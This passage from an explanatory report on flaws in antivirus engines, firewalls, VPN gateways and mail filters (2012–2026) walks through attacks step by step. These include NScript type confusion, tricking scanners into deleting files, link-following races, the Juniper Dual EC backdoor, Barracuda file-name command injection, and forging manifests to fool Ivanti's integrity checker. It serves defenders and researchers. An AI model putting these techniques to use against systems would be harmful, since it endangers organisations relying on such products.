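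Symantec's engine also contained open-source code for opening archives, which the company had not updated for at least seven years. In that time others had published dozens of flaws in the code, some with ready-made attacks, so an attacker would not have had to discover a new one. Symantec fixed the reported bugs quickly, and Ormandy thanked its security team for that. But some affected products could not update themselves, so administrators had to install the fixes by hand.

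### A script interpreter with SYSTEM rights

On 6 May 2017, Ormandy and a Project Zero colleague, Natalie Silvanovich, found a flaw that affected far more people because it was in Microsoft's Malware Protection Engine, which came with Windows. The engine does the scanning for Windows Defender and Microsoft's other antivirus products. The flaw's public identifier, or CVE number, is CVE-2017-0290.

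Malicious web pages often hide their purpose in JavaScript, the language of scripts on the web, so the engine contained an interpreter called NScript that ran suspicious scripts to see what they did. Browsers run JavaScript too, but they confine it in a sandbox because a stranger wrote it. NScript ran strangers' code as SYSTEM with no sandbox. The researchers' report, which Exploit-DB's *Microsoft Security Essentials / SCEP (Microsoft Windows 8/8.1/10 / Windows Server)* (2017) reproduces, explains the attack:

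1. The attacker gets a file onto the disk by any route. The researchers used a web page that started a download by itself. The file's name and type make no difference, because the engine identifies content on its own.
2. The engine decides whether the file looks enough like a script to be worth running. Adding some complicated comments was enough to tip the decision.
3. The script creates an error message, but supplies a number where the message text should be, and asks NScript to convert the error to text.
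4. NScript does not check what it has received and calls a routine that measures the length of a text. For long texts the engine normally stores the memory address where the text is. The routine therefore treats the attacker's number as an address.
5. At that address the routine looks up the location of a function and jumps to it. An attacker who controls the memory there decides what the processor runs next.

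Programmers call this type confusion because the program handles one type of data as if it were another. The researchers' test file only crashed the engine, but the engine was using an address they had chosen when it crashed.

A company could not easily filter out such files before they reached its computers, because a filter would have needed all the engine's parsers to find the script. The engine opened archives nested to any depth, including obscure formats such as one from the Amiga, a 1980s home computer. Mail and web servers that ran the engine were also exposed.

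CERT-EU records that Microsoft released an emergency update on 8 May, two days after the discovery. The company knew of no attacks at that point and rated exploitation within the next 30 days as "less likely".

### Opening encrypted web traffic

Browser makers worried about how antivirus products inspected web traffic, as well as about their parsers. A growing share of websites, including malicious ones, use HTTPS, which encrypts traffic between the browser and the site. Antivirus products cannot usefully inspect encrypted traffic from outside the connection, so many place themselves in the middle of it.

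A site normally proves its identity with a certificate, which the browser accepts only if an authority on its trusted list has signed it. The security product, or an administrator, adds the product's own root certificate to that list. When the user visits a bank's site, the product makes an encrypted connection to the bank, creates a new certificate in the bank's name, signs it with its own root and presents it to the browser. This results in two encrypted connections, and the product reads the unencrypted traffic between them. The slides for *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (Durumeric, Ma and colleagues, 2017) illustrate this setup.

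The browser can no longer check the bank's real certificate or the strength of the encryption between the antivirus product and the bank. It can check only its own connection to the product, which appears secure. If the product accepts outdated encryption, the user gets no warning. According to TLSeminar's *Understanding and Securing TLS*, the German journalist Hanno Böck tested three popular antivirus suites in 2015 and found that all of them lowered security, either by supporting weaker encryption or by exposing users to published attacks such as FREAK and CRIME.

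To learn how common interception was, Durumeric and colleagues examined connections as they arrived at websites. A browser sends its name and version with each request, and it opens encrypted connections in a characteristic way, for instance in the list of encryption methods it offers. An intercepting product usually passes on the browser's name but opens the connection to the website in its own way. If the name given is Firefox but the connection does not open as Firefox would open it, something has intercepted it. The researchers recorded how the major browsers and popular interception products open connections, and used these records to detect interception.

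*Understanding the prevalence of web traffic interception*, Bursztein's summary of a study he co-authored, reports that between 4% and 10% of encrypted web traffic was intercepted. The intercepting products were not always malicious, but they usually weakened the encryption. The range covers company network devices as well as antivirus programs on PCs, so it does not show how much of the damage antivirus vendors caused.

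### The vendors' case and the browser makers' complaint

Staff of Google and Mozilla, which make the Chrome and Firefox browsers, helped write the study. Their complaint about interception resembles the one about ASLR. Browser developers spend years on encryption and containing attacks, and then a security product undoes part of that work on the user's machine, where the browser can do little about it.

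Virus Bulletin's *Security products and HTTPS* (2017) gave the industry's side, arguing that attackers would use HTTPS to get past products that ignored encrypted traffic. It considered interception acceptable for an organisation, but never for a government, if the product did it well and users could still reach sites by another route, such as their own phones. It also conceded that the new measurements did not "paint a rosy picture". Most vendors evidently did not intercept traffic well in 2017.

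The vendors had a better case on parser flaws. They could point to the infections their products prevented, a benefit that none of these researchers tried to measure. The copy of Sophos that Ormandy attacked recognised about 3.9 million viruses, Trojans and worms, and ordinary users were far more likely to encounter one of those than an attack on the scanner. Neither Sophos in 2012 nor Microsoft in 2017 knew of anyone exploiting the flaws before they were fixed. This is limited evidence that nobody did, because a careful intruder who entered through the scanner would be hard to notice, but someone would have noticed a mass attack on the scale of Witty.

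In principle, vendors could also patch quickly through automatic updates, as Microsoft did in 2017. This did not help when the vendor was slow to write the fix, as Sophos was, or when the product could not update itself, as with some of Symantec's. Even after a fast fix, the engine still parsed hostile files with full privileges, so another bug would be just as serious.

### Microsoft's sandbox for Defender

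In October 2018, about 17 months after the NScript flaw, Microsoft made it possible to run Windows Defender Antivirus in a sandbox, and called it the first complete antivirus product able to do so. The company credited feedback from the security industry and researchers, and said the work was complex because it had to identify the high-risk areas without making the product slower or less effective.

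According to Help Net Security's *Windows Defender can now run inside a sandbox*, the developers had to split Defender's inspection functions into separate components. The division between sandboxed and privileged components matches the one Koret had described four years earlier. Stevens explains that an attacker who exploited a flaw like the one in NScript would then control only the sandbox, unless the attacker escaped it through another flaw.

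The Hacker News (2018) noted that Microsoft had left the sandbox off by default, so users who had read about it were the most likely to have it turned on.

Even with the sandbox on, the filter driver still runs in the kernel, and the main service and the cleaning code keep their high privileges. Attackers can turn an antivirus product's power to delete and repair files against the computer without corrupting any memory. From 2017 onwards, researchers showed how to do this in one product after another.

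## Antivirus cleaning functions used to damage or take over computers, 2017 to 2026

The security company SafeBreach (2022) used the example of a driver in the Windows system folder to explain how attacks that misuse antivirus deletion work. An ordinary user cannot delete the driver, because Windows checks the user's rights and blocks the deletion. An antivirus scanner running as SYSTEM can delete it, since any file might turn out to be malicious. A user can trigger a deletion by saving a file that looks like malware. If the user can also influence which file the scanner deletes, they may be able to make it delete the driver.

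The scanner in this example is a confused deputy. Windows checks the rights of the program that requests the deletion, and nothing in the request shows that the scanner is acting for somebody else. Defences such as ASLR do not help, because the scanner runs only its own code, as designed.

An attacker can misdirect a scanner by making a legitimate file look malicious or by making a malicious file's name point to a different file.

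### Making wanted files look malicious

The false positives of 2007 and 2010 were accidents. Wressnegger, Freeman and colleagues showed in *Automatically Inferring Malware Signatures for Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks* (2017) that an attacker could cause such errors deliberately and remotely, without finding a bug in the scanner.

The researchers first had to work out the signatures that scanners use to detect malware, which vendors keep secret. They altered part of a known malware file and scanned it again. If the scanner no longer raised an alarm, the altered part belonged to the signature. They altered large blocks first and then divided only the blocks that had stopped the alarm, which saved a great deal of time. They then compared several samples with the same label to find a general pattern.

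They tried this on 9,969 malware samples with ClamAV and four unnamed commercial products. ClamAV's signatures are public, so they could compare the patterns they derived with the originals, and about half matched almost perfectly. Across the five scanners, an average of 38% of the signatures were simple byte patterns (short runs of data). Most of the rest were checksums of a whole file or a large part of one, which are useless for this attack.

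Some of the byte patterns had little to do with what the malware did. One was mostly a Windows product key, which the malware used to check whether it was running in a particular research laboratory's test system. When the researchers copied the byte patterns into harmless programs, the scanners raised an alarm in 68% of cases. ClamAV did so in 95% of cases, but one commercial product, which apparently also checked the surrounding code, did so in 23%.

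The researchers then used the patterns in three attacks:

- Linux records failed logins in a file, including the user name that the visitor typed. An attacker guessing passwords could enter a pattern as a user name, and ClamAV would remove the log along with the evidence.
- The mail program Thunderbird kept a whole inbox in one file. A single email containing a pattern could make the scanner delete or quarantine all the user's messages.
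- The Chrome browser stored the names of cookies, the small records that keep users logged in to websites, unencrypted in one database. A website could set a cookie with a pattern as its name. The scanner then blocked the database, and the user had to log in again.

The first two attacks work only if the scanner is set to delete or quarantine files automatically. All three also require a program that stores text from strangers in the same file as valuable data. Apple Mail kept each message in its own file, so it would have lost only the attacker's email.

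Using scanners from several vendors, usually a sensible precaution, makes this attack easier. About 95% of the derived signatures set off an alarm in only one product, so one company's mail filter would let through an email that another company's desktop scanner would act on. Wressnegger and colleagues suggested that vendors tie signatures to particular file types and list files that the scanner must never quarantine. McAfee had promised such a list for Windows system files in 2010, but nobody could list every inbox and log in advance.

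Something similar had already happened outside the laboratory in 2014, when a pattern from Stoned, an old DOS virus, turned up in the Bitcoin blockchain, the shared transaction record that users of the currency keep on their computers. Microsoft Security Essentials mistook the blockchain file for malware and removed it. It is unclear who put the pattern there or whether they meant to cause trouble.

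### The time between checking a file and acting on it

A scanner checks a file and then, if it looks malicious, deletes, quarantines or repairs it. If the scanner stores only the file's path, meaning its name and the folders it is in, the user may be able to change where that path leads between the two steps, so that the scanner deletes a different file from the one it checked. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, or a race, because the attacker has to make the change before the scanner acts. When the change involves a redirected path, the usual term is link following.

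Operating systems offer such redirections so that, for instance, a user can move a folder to a larger disk without breaking the programs that use it. By default, Windows lets only administrators create one kind, the symbolic link, because attackers had often misused it. But any user can create a junction, which redirects one folder to another.

In April 2020 RACK911 Labs' *Exploiting (Almost) Every Antivirus Software* listed 28 products with flaws of this type: 12 for Windows, nine for macOS and seven for Linux. They included products from Kaspersky, McAfee, Sophos, Bitdefender and F-Secure. The testers could delete the antivirus program's own files, which disabled it, or operating system files, which could force the owner to reinstall everything. On Windows they could delete only files that were not in use. With some products an attacker did not need good timing, because they could repeat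 the attempt until it worked.

The vendors confirmed the flaws in all 28 products. The failure rate is unknown because RACK911 did not say how many products it had tested. Several vendors appear on the list two or three times. The company began reporting the flaws in autumn 2018 and gave every vendor at least six months. It complained that many had shown no urgency, although almost all had released fixes by the end of April 2020.

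RACK911 Labs advised vendors to work on files in users' folders with the lowest possible rights. A scanner that used only the user's rights could not delete a driver on that user's behalf. But it also could not remove malware that had already gained higher rights, so vendors cannot follow this advice everywhere. Where a scanner must keep its full rights, it has to make sure the file it deletes is the one it checked.

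When SafeBreach tested 11 antivirus and EDR products in 2022, its first attempts to redirect a deletion failed. Some products kept control of the suspicious file so that the user could not swap anything, and others detected that the file had gone and took no further action. The attack worked only when a product could not delete the file at once and postponed the deletion until the computer restarted. This gave the attacker plenty of time to make the swap, and after the restart the deletion followed the redirected path.

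Six of the 11 products were vulnerable: Microsoft Defender, Defender for Endpoint, SentinelOne, Trend Micro Apex One, Avast and AVG. The two Microsoft products shared one engine for deleting files, and Avast and AVG shared their code, so the six products had four separate flaws. The five that resisted the attack included CrowdStrike's and McAfee's products. In *Aikido*, the slides for the study, Yair suspected that these would also fail if someone found a way to make them postpone a deletion.

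SafeBreach built a wiper, a type of malware that destroys data, to show what the flaw could do. Wipers normally need administrator rights, but this one ran as an ordinary user and used the security product to delete files. It could erase an administrator's files or remove drivers so that the computer no longer started. The Windows ransomware protection that stops untrusted programs from changing protected folders allowed the deletions because it treats antivirus software as trusted. Microsoft, Trend Micro and the owner of Avast and AVG released fixes before SafeBreach published its findings in December 2022. SafeBreach listed no fix from SentinelOne.

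Fixes for such flaws can sometimes be bypassed. In a later SafeBreach talk, *EDR = Erase Data Remotely*, Bar and Cohen (2024) described a flaw from 2023, a way around its fix, and a way around the second fix.

An attacker who can only delete files may still be able to take over the computer. Zero Day Initiative's *Abusing Arbitrary File Deletes to Escalate Privilege and Other Great Tricks* explains that this used to be difficult, because Windows has hardly any files whose loss weakens its security. Researchers then found a more general method that uses Windows Installer, the service that installs programs.

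### Four flaws in Microsoft Defender in 2026

In April 2026 a researcher using the names Nightmare Eclipse and Chaotic Eclipse began publishing working attacks on Microsoft Defender. All were zero-days, meaning no fix existed when they were published. An attacker already had to be running a program on the computer. Three of the four flaws then let an attacker with an ordinary account gain SYSTEM privileges.

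| Flaw | Class | What the attacker gained | Attack published | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueHammer (CVE-2026-33825) | Access control not fine-grained enough | SYSTEM rights | 3 April | 14 April |
| RedSun (CVE-2026-41091) | Link following | SYSTEM rights | 15 April | 19 May |
| UnDefend (CVE-2026-45498) | Uncontrolled use of resources | Disruption of Defender | April | 19 May |
| RoguePlanet (CVE-2026-50656) | Link following | SYSTEM rights | June | 8 July |

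The security company Huntress analysed the first three. BlueHammer worked while Defender was installing what should have been new signatures. It redirected Defender to the database where Windows keeps users' passwords in scrambled form, which Defender then copied to a place where an ordinary user could read it. Most race conditions are hard to exploit because they last only a fraction of a second, but BlueHammer could pause Defender at the right moment, which gave the attacker more time.

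RedSun misused Defender's repair function. While Defender was restoring a file to its original folder, RedSun redirected the file to a Windows system folder. An attacker could then replace a file that Windows runs as SYSTEM with their own program.

Instead of making Defender misuse its rights, UnDefend locked the signature files before Defender could open them. This left Defender with outdated signatures or none until UnDefend stopped running. MITRE's *CVE-2026-45498* (2026) gives it a severity score of 4 out of 10, compared with 7.8 for each of the others. RoguePlanet exploited another race condition, this time during a scan, according to Hive Pro's *RoguePlanet* (2026). It worked on fully updated computers even if the user had turned off Defender's real-time protection.

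Attackers used at least two of the flaws. Microsoft (2026) marked RedSun as exploited when it released the fix. The next day, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added RedSun and UnDefend to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use. Help Net Security's *Microsoft Defender vulnerabilities exploited in the wild (CVE-2026-41091, CVE-2026-45498)* (2026) reported that federal civilian agencies had until 3 June to install the fixes or stop using the product.

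Official records differ on whether BlueHammer has been exploited. CISA added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 22 April, according to NIST (2026), the US standards institute. But Microsoft (2026) still listed it as unexploited in an entry revised eight days later. The NIST record also links to Huntress's report of a failed attempt, so CISA may have counted an attack that Microsoft did not.

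Microsoft (2026) recorded no exploitation of RoguePlanet but considered it likely. On 17 June, CISA knew of a published demonstration but no attacks, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2026).

These flaws were in the user-mode part of Defender. STAR Labs (2026), for example, traced BlueHammer to Defender's main service. Moving security products out of the kernel would not have prevented them. Microsoft's 2018 sandbox does not solve the problem either, because the cleaning code runs outside it.

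### The dispute over publication

Most researchers who find a flaw tell the vendor privately and wait for a fix before publishing, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Nightmare Eclipse did not do this and blamed Microsoft. According to BornCity's *Windows Defender 0-days* (2026), the researcher had apparently reported a Defender flaw to the company, which responded negatively. The Record reported that the researcher also accused Microsoft of deleting their account with its security response centre, withholding payments for earlier findings and removing their name from at least one advisory. SecurityWeek noted that the details of the disagreement remained unknown.

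Microsoft replied on 27 May in *A shared responsibility* (2026), saying that nobody had shared the details with the company before publication and that releasing attack code for unpatched flaws was "never justifiable". It said it would continue to accept reports from anyone, whatever their past dealings with the company, but that its Digital Crimes Unit would keep bringing cases against attackers "and those that enable their criminal activity".

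Many researchers took the last remark as a threat. Lawfare argued that Microsoft had blurred the line between criminals and people doing research in good faith. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, found Microsoft's alarm easy to understand, but reported that disclosure experts worried such language would discourage other researchers from working with Microsoft. Some were already siding with Nightmare Eclipse, who wrote on 29 May that several people had offered flaws of their own for free, according to The Stack.

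A few days later Microsoft said it had "no intention to pursue action" against people for conducting or publishing security research, though it reserved the right to act against anyone who broke the law and caused harm. The dispute continued, and RoguePlanet appeared within hours of Microsoft's June security updates, too late for them to include a fix.

Microsoft was right that publication put its customers at risk. Huntress found an intruder trying BlueHammer on a customer's network on 10 April, a week after its release and four days before the fix. In the same investigation, Huntress found RedSun on 16 April, one day after its release and more than a month before Microsoft fixed it. These findings don't show whether Microsoft had treated the researcher badly or how long the fixes would have taken without the publicity.

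None of the three tools appears to have worked for the intruder, who made several mistakes and seemed not to understand UnDefend. Defender detected and quarantined BlueHammer. The intruder had probably reached the network through a compromised login to a FortiGate VPN gateway, a security appliance that lets staff connect from outside.

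## Firewalls, VPN gateways and mail filters as entry points, 2015 to 2026

Since 2015, attackers have repeatedly broken into firewalls, mail filters and VPN gateways such as the FortiGate, and used them to reach the networks they were meant to protect. In one case, somebody altered a product before the manufacturer shipped it.

### Why attackers choose appliances

A VPN gateway encrypts its users' traffic, but it has to accept connections from anyone on the internet before it can check their passwords. It usually checks them against the organisation's account directory, often using an account of its own. A mail filter opens attachments from strangers and stores some of the organisation's mail. An attacker who takes over either device may therefore get passwords and private messages as well as a position inside the network. According to SANS, CISA similarly said that these devices interest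 attackers because they reach far into a network and connect to the systems that manage identities.

Intruders can also go unnoticed on an appliance for a long time. Most edge devices (equipment at the boundary of a network) have no EDR software, according to *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of the zero-days of 2025. Owners often cannot inspect these devices by other means either. For example, Ivanti's VPN gateways may have encrypted disks that limit what an investigator can collect, according to CISA's *Threat Actors Exploit Multiple Vulnerabilities in Ivanti Connect Secure and Policy Secure* (2024).

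Some appliances run old code. A device can keep working for years after its manufacturer stops supplying fixes, and even a supported one may contain outdated components. CISA advised buyers to prefer vendors who supply a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product, partly because the list would reveal obsolete operating systems.

### Unauthorised code in Juniper's firewalls

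In December 2015 Juniper Networks announced that an internal review had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls and VPN gateways. One change let anyone who knew a certain password log in as administrator, and a second made it possible to decrypt recorded VPN traffic. Juniper gave few details, so Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues reconstructed the history of the changes from dozens of ScreenOS versions in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (2018).

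VPN connections need unguessable secret keys, which ScreenOS made with a random number generator. From 2008 it used Dual EC, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) had designed and NIST had made a standard. Dual EC keeps a secret number, called its state, and uses two public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point on the curve by a whole number is easy, but there is no publicly known practical way to work out that number from the result.

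This protects the generator unless somebody knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person can predict its output as follows:

1. The generator's state is s. It multiplies Q by s and outputs most of the first coordinate of the resulting point, sQ.
2. It also multiplies P by s. The first coordinate of sP becomes its next state.
3. The attacker sees the output and reconstructs the point sQ. ScreenOS revealed 30 of the coordinate's 32 bytes, which left 65,536 possibilities to try.
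4. The attacker multiplies sQ by d. Since d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, the result gives the next state, and from this the attacker can calculate everything the generator will produce afterwards.

Whoever chooses Q can arrange to know d. Two Microsoft cryptographers pointed this out in 2007, and in 2013 press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden strongly implied that the NSA had deliberately designed the weakness. Juniper then assured its customers that ScreenOS was protected because it used Juniper's own Q and passed the output of Dual EC through a second generator, X9.31, so that outsiders never saw the raw numbers.

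The second protection had never worked. ScreenOS was supposed to run X9.31 in a loop, producing eight bytes at a time until a counter passed 31. But in the default configuration, it first called a routine that used the same counter for another purpose and left it at 32. The loop therefore never ran, and ScreenOS returned the raw Dual EC output, which was still in the shared buffer that X9.31 should have overwritten.

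The 2008 version that introduced this error also lengthened the nonce, a random number the gateway sends at the start of each connection, from 20 bytes to 32. An attacker needs about 26 bytes to reconstruct the point, so the old 20-byte nonces would have been too short. As far as the researchers know, Juniper's own engineers made these changes, but the researchers could not find out why.

In 2012 someone got into Juniper's source code and replaced Q. They also changed the expected answer in a self-test, which would otherwise have failed. The intruder needed to change almost nothing else, because Juniper had already built the rest of the mechanism. When Juniper gave its assurance in 2013, ScreenOS no longer contained Juniper's Q. The administrator password was apparently a separate change, made before April 2013.

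To test their account, Checkoway and colleagues bought a Juniper gateway, installed a Q for which they knew d, and set up three kinds of VPN connection. They decrypted each connection using only its packets. Some configurations would have been harder to attack. With one older protocol, for instance, the attacker would also have had to guess a password shared by both ends.

Customers who kept ScreenOS up to date between 2012 and 2015 received the altered code in official releases. Anderson had warned of this kind of "trap door" in 1972. Neither customers nor outside testers were likely to find it, because the altered generator's output looked as random as before. A laboratory had certified ScreenOS with X9.31 as its generator without noticing that X9.31 never ran. Decrypting recorded traffic leaves no trace on the gateway, so the researchers could not tell whether the intruder had done it.

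Juniper's first patch restored its earlier value of Q, a parameter of the Dual EC random number generator. The company committed to removing Dual EC only after the press had covered the researchers' findings, and even after a congressional hearing it did not explain how it had generated that Q.

### A file name that ran as a command

The Barracuda Email Security Gateway screens an organisation's incoming mail. In 2022 attackers found that they could take it over with an attachment, much as Ormandy had done with Sophos ten years earlier. This time they did not need to corrupt any memory. Larsen, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability (CVE-2023-2868) Exploited Globally by Aggressive and Skilled Actor*, traced the attack for Mandiant, Google's incident-response business:

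1. The attacker emails a TAR archive, a common format for bundling files. The name of the archive can end in .jpg or .dat.
2. The gateway unpacks the archive to examine what is inside. It does this by writing a command as a line of text and inserting the name of each archived file.
3. One of the files has a name that contains quotation marks and backticks. The system treats text between backticks as a command in its own right and runs it.
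4. That command connects the gateway to the attacker's server, which can then send it further commands. They run with the gateway's own privileges.

The attackers used command injection, placing a command in the name of a file inside an archive. Each archive that Mandiant recovered held five files of random text, and only the first file's name contained the command. A simple check on the file name would have prevented the attack.

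The emails were badly written, and some still contained placeholder text. Mandiant thought the attackers probably wanted them to look like ordinary spam so that analysts would not investigate. The attack worked even if the filter rejected the message, because it took place while the gateway was screening it.

The first known attack emails date from 10 October 2022, and Barracuda discovered the attacks on 19 May 2023, more than seven months later. It began sending patches within two days. The attackers, whom Mandiant linked with high confidence to the Chinese state, changed their malware almost at once so the patches would not remove it. They were especially active from 22 to 24 May, when they targeted victims in at least 16 countries.

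One of the attackers' tools read the headers of incoming mail and ran any commands hidden there, which let them control the gateway by email. Another hid processes whose names began with "Bar", probably to conceal a program the attackers had named BarracudaMailService.

On 6 June Barracuda told affected customers to replace their appliances. CISA repeated the advice in *Barracuda Networks Releases Update to Address ESG Vulnerability* (2023), and the FBI told owners to isolate the devices as well, according to HSToday's *Suspected PRC Cyber Actors Continue to Globally Exploit Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability*. Replacing hardware can be necessary even when the flaw is in software, because a patch closes the hole but may not remove an intruder who already controls the device.

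The attackers had apparently expected this too. Soon after the announcement, they installed another program on a few important targets to interfere with restoring devices from backups, according to TechTarget's *Mandiant reveals new backdoors used in Barracuda ESG attacks*. They also searched the mail stored on the gateways for passwords. In several cases they found one in plain text and logged in to the victim's webmail on the first attempt, so they could keep reading the mail after the gateway was gone.

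Mandiant's technical chief told SecurityWeek that the attackers had broken into the appliances of hundreds of organisations. Almost a third of these organisations were government agencies. TechTarget reported that only 5% of appliances were compromised. Mandiant found no new break-ins through the flaw after the patch.

### Ivanti's integrity checker

Owners can see little of what happens inside an appliance, so some vendors supply a tool that looks for tampering. The American company Ivanti released an integrity checker for its VPN gateway Connect Secure, formerly called Pulse Connect Secure, on 31 March 2021, according to CISA's *Exploitation of Pulse Connect Secure Vulnerabilities* (2021). The checker compares the files on the gateway with a manifest, which lists the files that should be there and a hash of each. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, so altering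 a file changes its hash. Ivanti offered both a built-in and an external version of the checker.

In January 2024 the security company Volexity reported that attackers were combining two flaws in Ivanti's Connect Secure VPN gateway, one to skip the login and the other to run commands. The attacks had begun by early December. Ivanti published a temporary defence, but the attackers learned to bypass it, and the company then disclosed three more flaws. CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect the gateways, according to TechTarget. The attackers had collected passwords stored on the devices and used them to move further into networks. In some cases they gained control of an organisation's entire account system.

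CISA investigated these break-ins and found web shells (hidden pages used for remote control) on gateways that both versions of the checker had passed. On some devices the attackers had restored the files they altered, leaving no changes to find.

CISA then installed a downloadable version of the gateway on a closed network to see how far an attacker could get. Its researchers retrieved a domain administrator's password in plain text, because the gateway had saved it during set-up. They also kept full control of the gateway through upgrades and factory resets, while the checker reported a clean installation. CISA urged organisations to consider this risk when deciding whether to keep using the product.

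CyberScoop's *Ivanti integrity checker tool needs latest update to work* reported that Ivanti disputed parts of this. According to SC Media's *CISA warns of root persistence in hacked Ivanti devices*, Ivanti released an improved external checker and argued that a remote attacker who tried the laboratory technique would lose the connection to the gateway. CISA's test does not settle that point because CISA ran it in a laboratory, not on a customer's live system. CISA also found that the checker had missed real break-ins, and that finding did not depend on the laboratory test.

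In mid-December 2024, attackers began exploiting another flaw in Ivanti Connect Secure, CVE-2025-0282, a buffer overflow that they could exploit without logging in. Ivanti disclosed it on 8 January 2025. Mandiant attributed the attacks to the same group it had blamed for those a year earlier, which it suspected of links to China. *Ivanti Connect Secure VPN Targeted in New Zero-Day Exploitation* (Wolfram, Murchie and colleagues, 2025) describes how the group dealt with upgrades and with Ivanti's integrity checker.

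The attackers first turned off a security feature of the operating system and stopped the gateway from sending its logs elsewhere. On some gateways they then replaced part of the upgrade program. An administrator who tried to install the fix saw a progress bar go through thirteen steps. The gateway then displayed the new version number but kept running the old software. The attackers got this past the checker by calculating new hashes for the files they had altered and writing them into the manifest.

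A second piece of malware allowed a real upgrade to go ahead and copied itself into the new version. The manifest's digital signature should have exposed any change to the list, so the malware created a new pair of keys, signed the altered manifest with one key and stored the other beside it for the checker to use.

Even so, the checker helped reveal the attacks. Ivanti told The Record that the checker had identified the activity on the day it occurred (*Chinese spies targeting new Ivanti vulnerability, Mandiant says*), and Mandiant confirmed that it was among the tools that led Ivanti and its customers to the break-ins. On one compromised gateway, the external scan completed fewer steps than usual. A failed scan was therefore good evidence of an intruder, but customers could not rely on a clean scan to rule one out.

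A checker that gets its list of correct files from the device it is checking does not meet Anderson's second requirement, that nobody can tamper with the mechanism. CISA recommended products that customers can restore from trusted media. The agency wrote that if the software on a device can modify the tool that validates it, the only way to restore trust is to send the device back to the manufacturer.

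### Google's count for 2025

Charrier and colleagues at Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. Forty-three of the 90 were in products made for organisations, the highest number and share so far. Security and networking products accounted for 21 of those 43. They also counted 14 zero-days that affected edge devices.

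State espionage groups seem particularly interested in these products. Just over half of the zero-days that Google attributed to such groups involved edge devices or security appliances.

These figures have several limits:

- They include only attacks that somebody detected and disclosed. Charrier and colleagues think 14 is probably too low for edge devices, because so few of them have software that would notice an attack.
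- The category of 21 combines security products with networking products, so it does not show how many of the flaws were in safeguards.
- Each flaw counts once, however many victims it had. The Barracuda flaw, with hundreds of victims, would count the same as one that attackers used against a single office.
- There is no denominator. The count does not show how many appliances were in use, so it cannot give the risk of owning one. Insurers' claims data come closer to that.

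The count shows that skilled attackers consider security appliances worth using a zero-day on, but an organisation would not necessarily be safer without them. Staff would still need to connect from outside, and whatever replaced the gateway would also have to be reachable from the internet.

### What manufacturers changed

Manufacturers have improved their response in some ways. Mandiant praised Barracuda for its openness and for sharing data from all its appliances, which let investigators measure the whole campaign. Ivanti updated its checker and worked with outside investigators in both years.

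In its 2024 advisory on Ivanti, CISA urged manufacturers to prevent more flaws by adopting its "Secure by Design" principles, under which they take more responsibility for security. It also told customers to favour vendors that have a public policy for receiving reports of flaws, assign CVE numbers promptly and announce clearly when support will end.

Vendors have made little progress on the flaws themselves. Charrier and colleagues found that the common faults in security and networking products in 2025 were a failure to check input and incomplete checks on what a user may do. Barracuda's file-name flaw was of the first type. Command injection was still common in appliances with web interfaces, although programmers have known for decades how to avoid it.

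Web browsers, by comparison, accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days in 2025, far below their share in 2021 and 2022. Google's researchers credit years of work to make browsers harder to attack, but add that attackers have also become better at hiding.

A manufacturer can fix a flaw and still leave customers exposed if it doesn't disclose the fix. In late 2025 Google obtained a working attack on SonicWall's SMA 1000 remote-access appliances that combined three flaws. The first let the attacker in as administrator, the second let them run commands, and the third gave them full control of the device. SonicWall had fixed the second in March 2024 without announcing it or assigning a CVE number, so customers who prioritize updates by published flaws would have had no reason to hurry to install that update. The third was a zero-day, which SonicWall fixed in December 2025 after Google reported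 it.

Attackers may also be getting better information about these products. In 2025, a group that Google links to China broke into technology companies and stole intellectual property, possibly including source code. Charrier and colleagues suggest that the group could use the stolen material to find new flaws and attack the companies' customers.

They also predicted in March 2026 that AI would speed up the work of both attackers, who could use it to find flaws and write exploits, and manufacturers, who could use it to find and fix flaws before anyone exploited them. Fixes protect appliances only if customers install them, and some manufacturers no longer supply fixes for devices still in service.

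### What CISA has ordered

CISA can give binding orders to US federal civilian agencies, and in 2025 and 2026 it issued several about edge devices. One of these, the 2025 emergency directive *ED 25-03*, required agencies to look for and deal with possible break-ins on Cisco devices. CISA quoted its acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, on the "alarming ease" with which an attacker could exploit flaws in the devices and remain on them.

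By October 2025, CISA had issued another emergency directive, on devices made by F5. Federal agencies also depend on the equipment of their cloud providers, which had to report whether the directive affected them. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, told agencies in *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025) to assume that any provider that had not replied was unaffected. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults would suggest assuming that such a provider was affected.

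In February 2026 CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-02 on edge devices that no longer receive fixes. It requires US federal agencies to update edge devices at once where they can do so without disrupting vital work. Agencies had three months to list their unsupported devices and have until February 2027 to replace those whose support had already ended, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*. Further deadlines extend the schedule to two years in all, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *CISA Tells Agencies to Remove These Vulnerable Edge Devices*. The order does not bind companies or other governments, but CISA urges everyone to do the same in *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), which the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre co-signed.

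Replacing old devices removes flaws that nobody will ever fix, but it would not have prevented the attacks on Juniper, Barracuda or Ivanti customers, whose products still had manufacturer support. CISA's 2024 advice on VPN gateways is more useful in such cases. The agency told organisations to install fixes within 24 to 48 hours of disclosure, give the gateway's directory account as few rights as possible and limit the gateway's outbound internet connections. Unlike fast patching, the other two measures can help in the months before anyone discovers an attack. In the Barracuda attack, for example, the mail filter had to connect to the attackers' server. A rule allowing connections only to necessary servers could have blocked that.

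## The CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024

The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 began with a faulty update, not an attack. Mark Green, chairman of the House Committee on Homeland Security, called it the largest IT outage in history, according to *An Outage Strikes* (2025), the committee's record of a September 2024 hearing.

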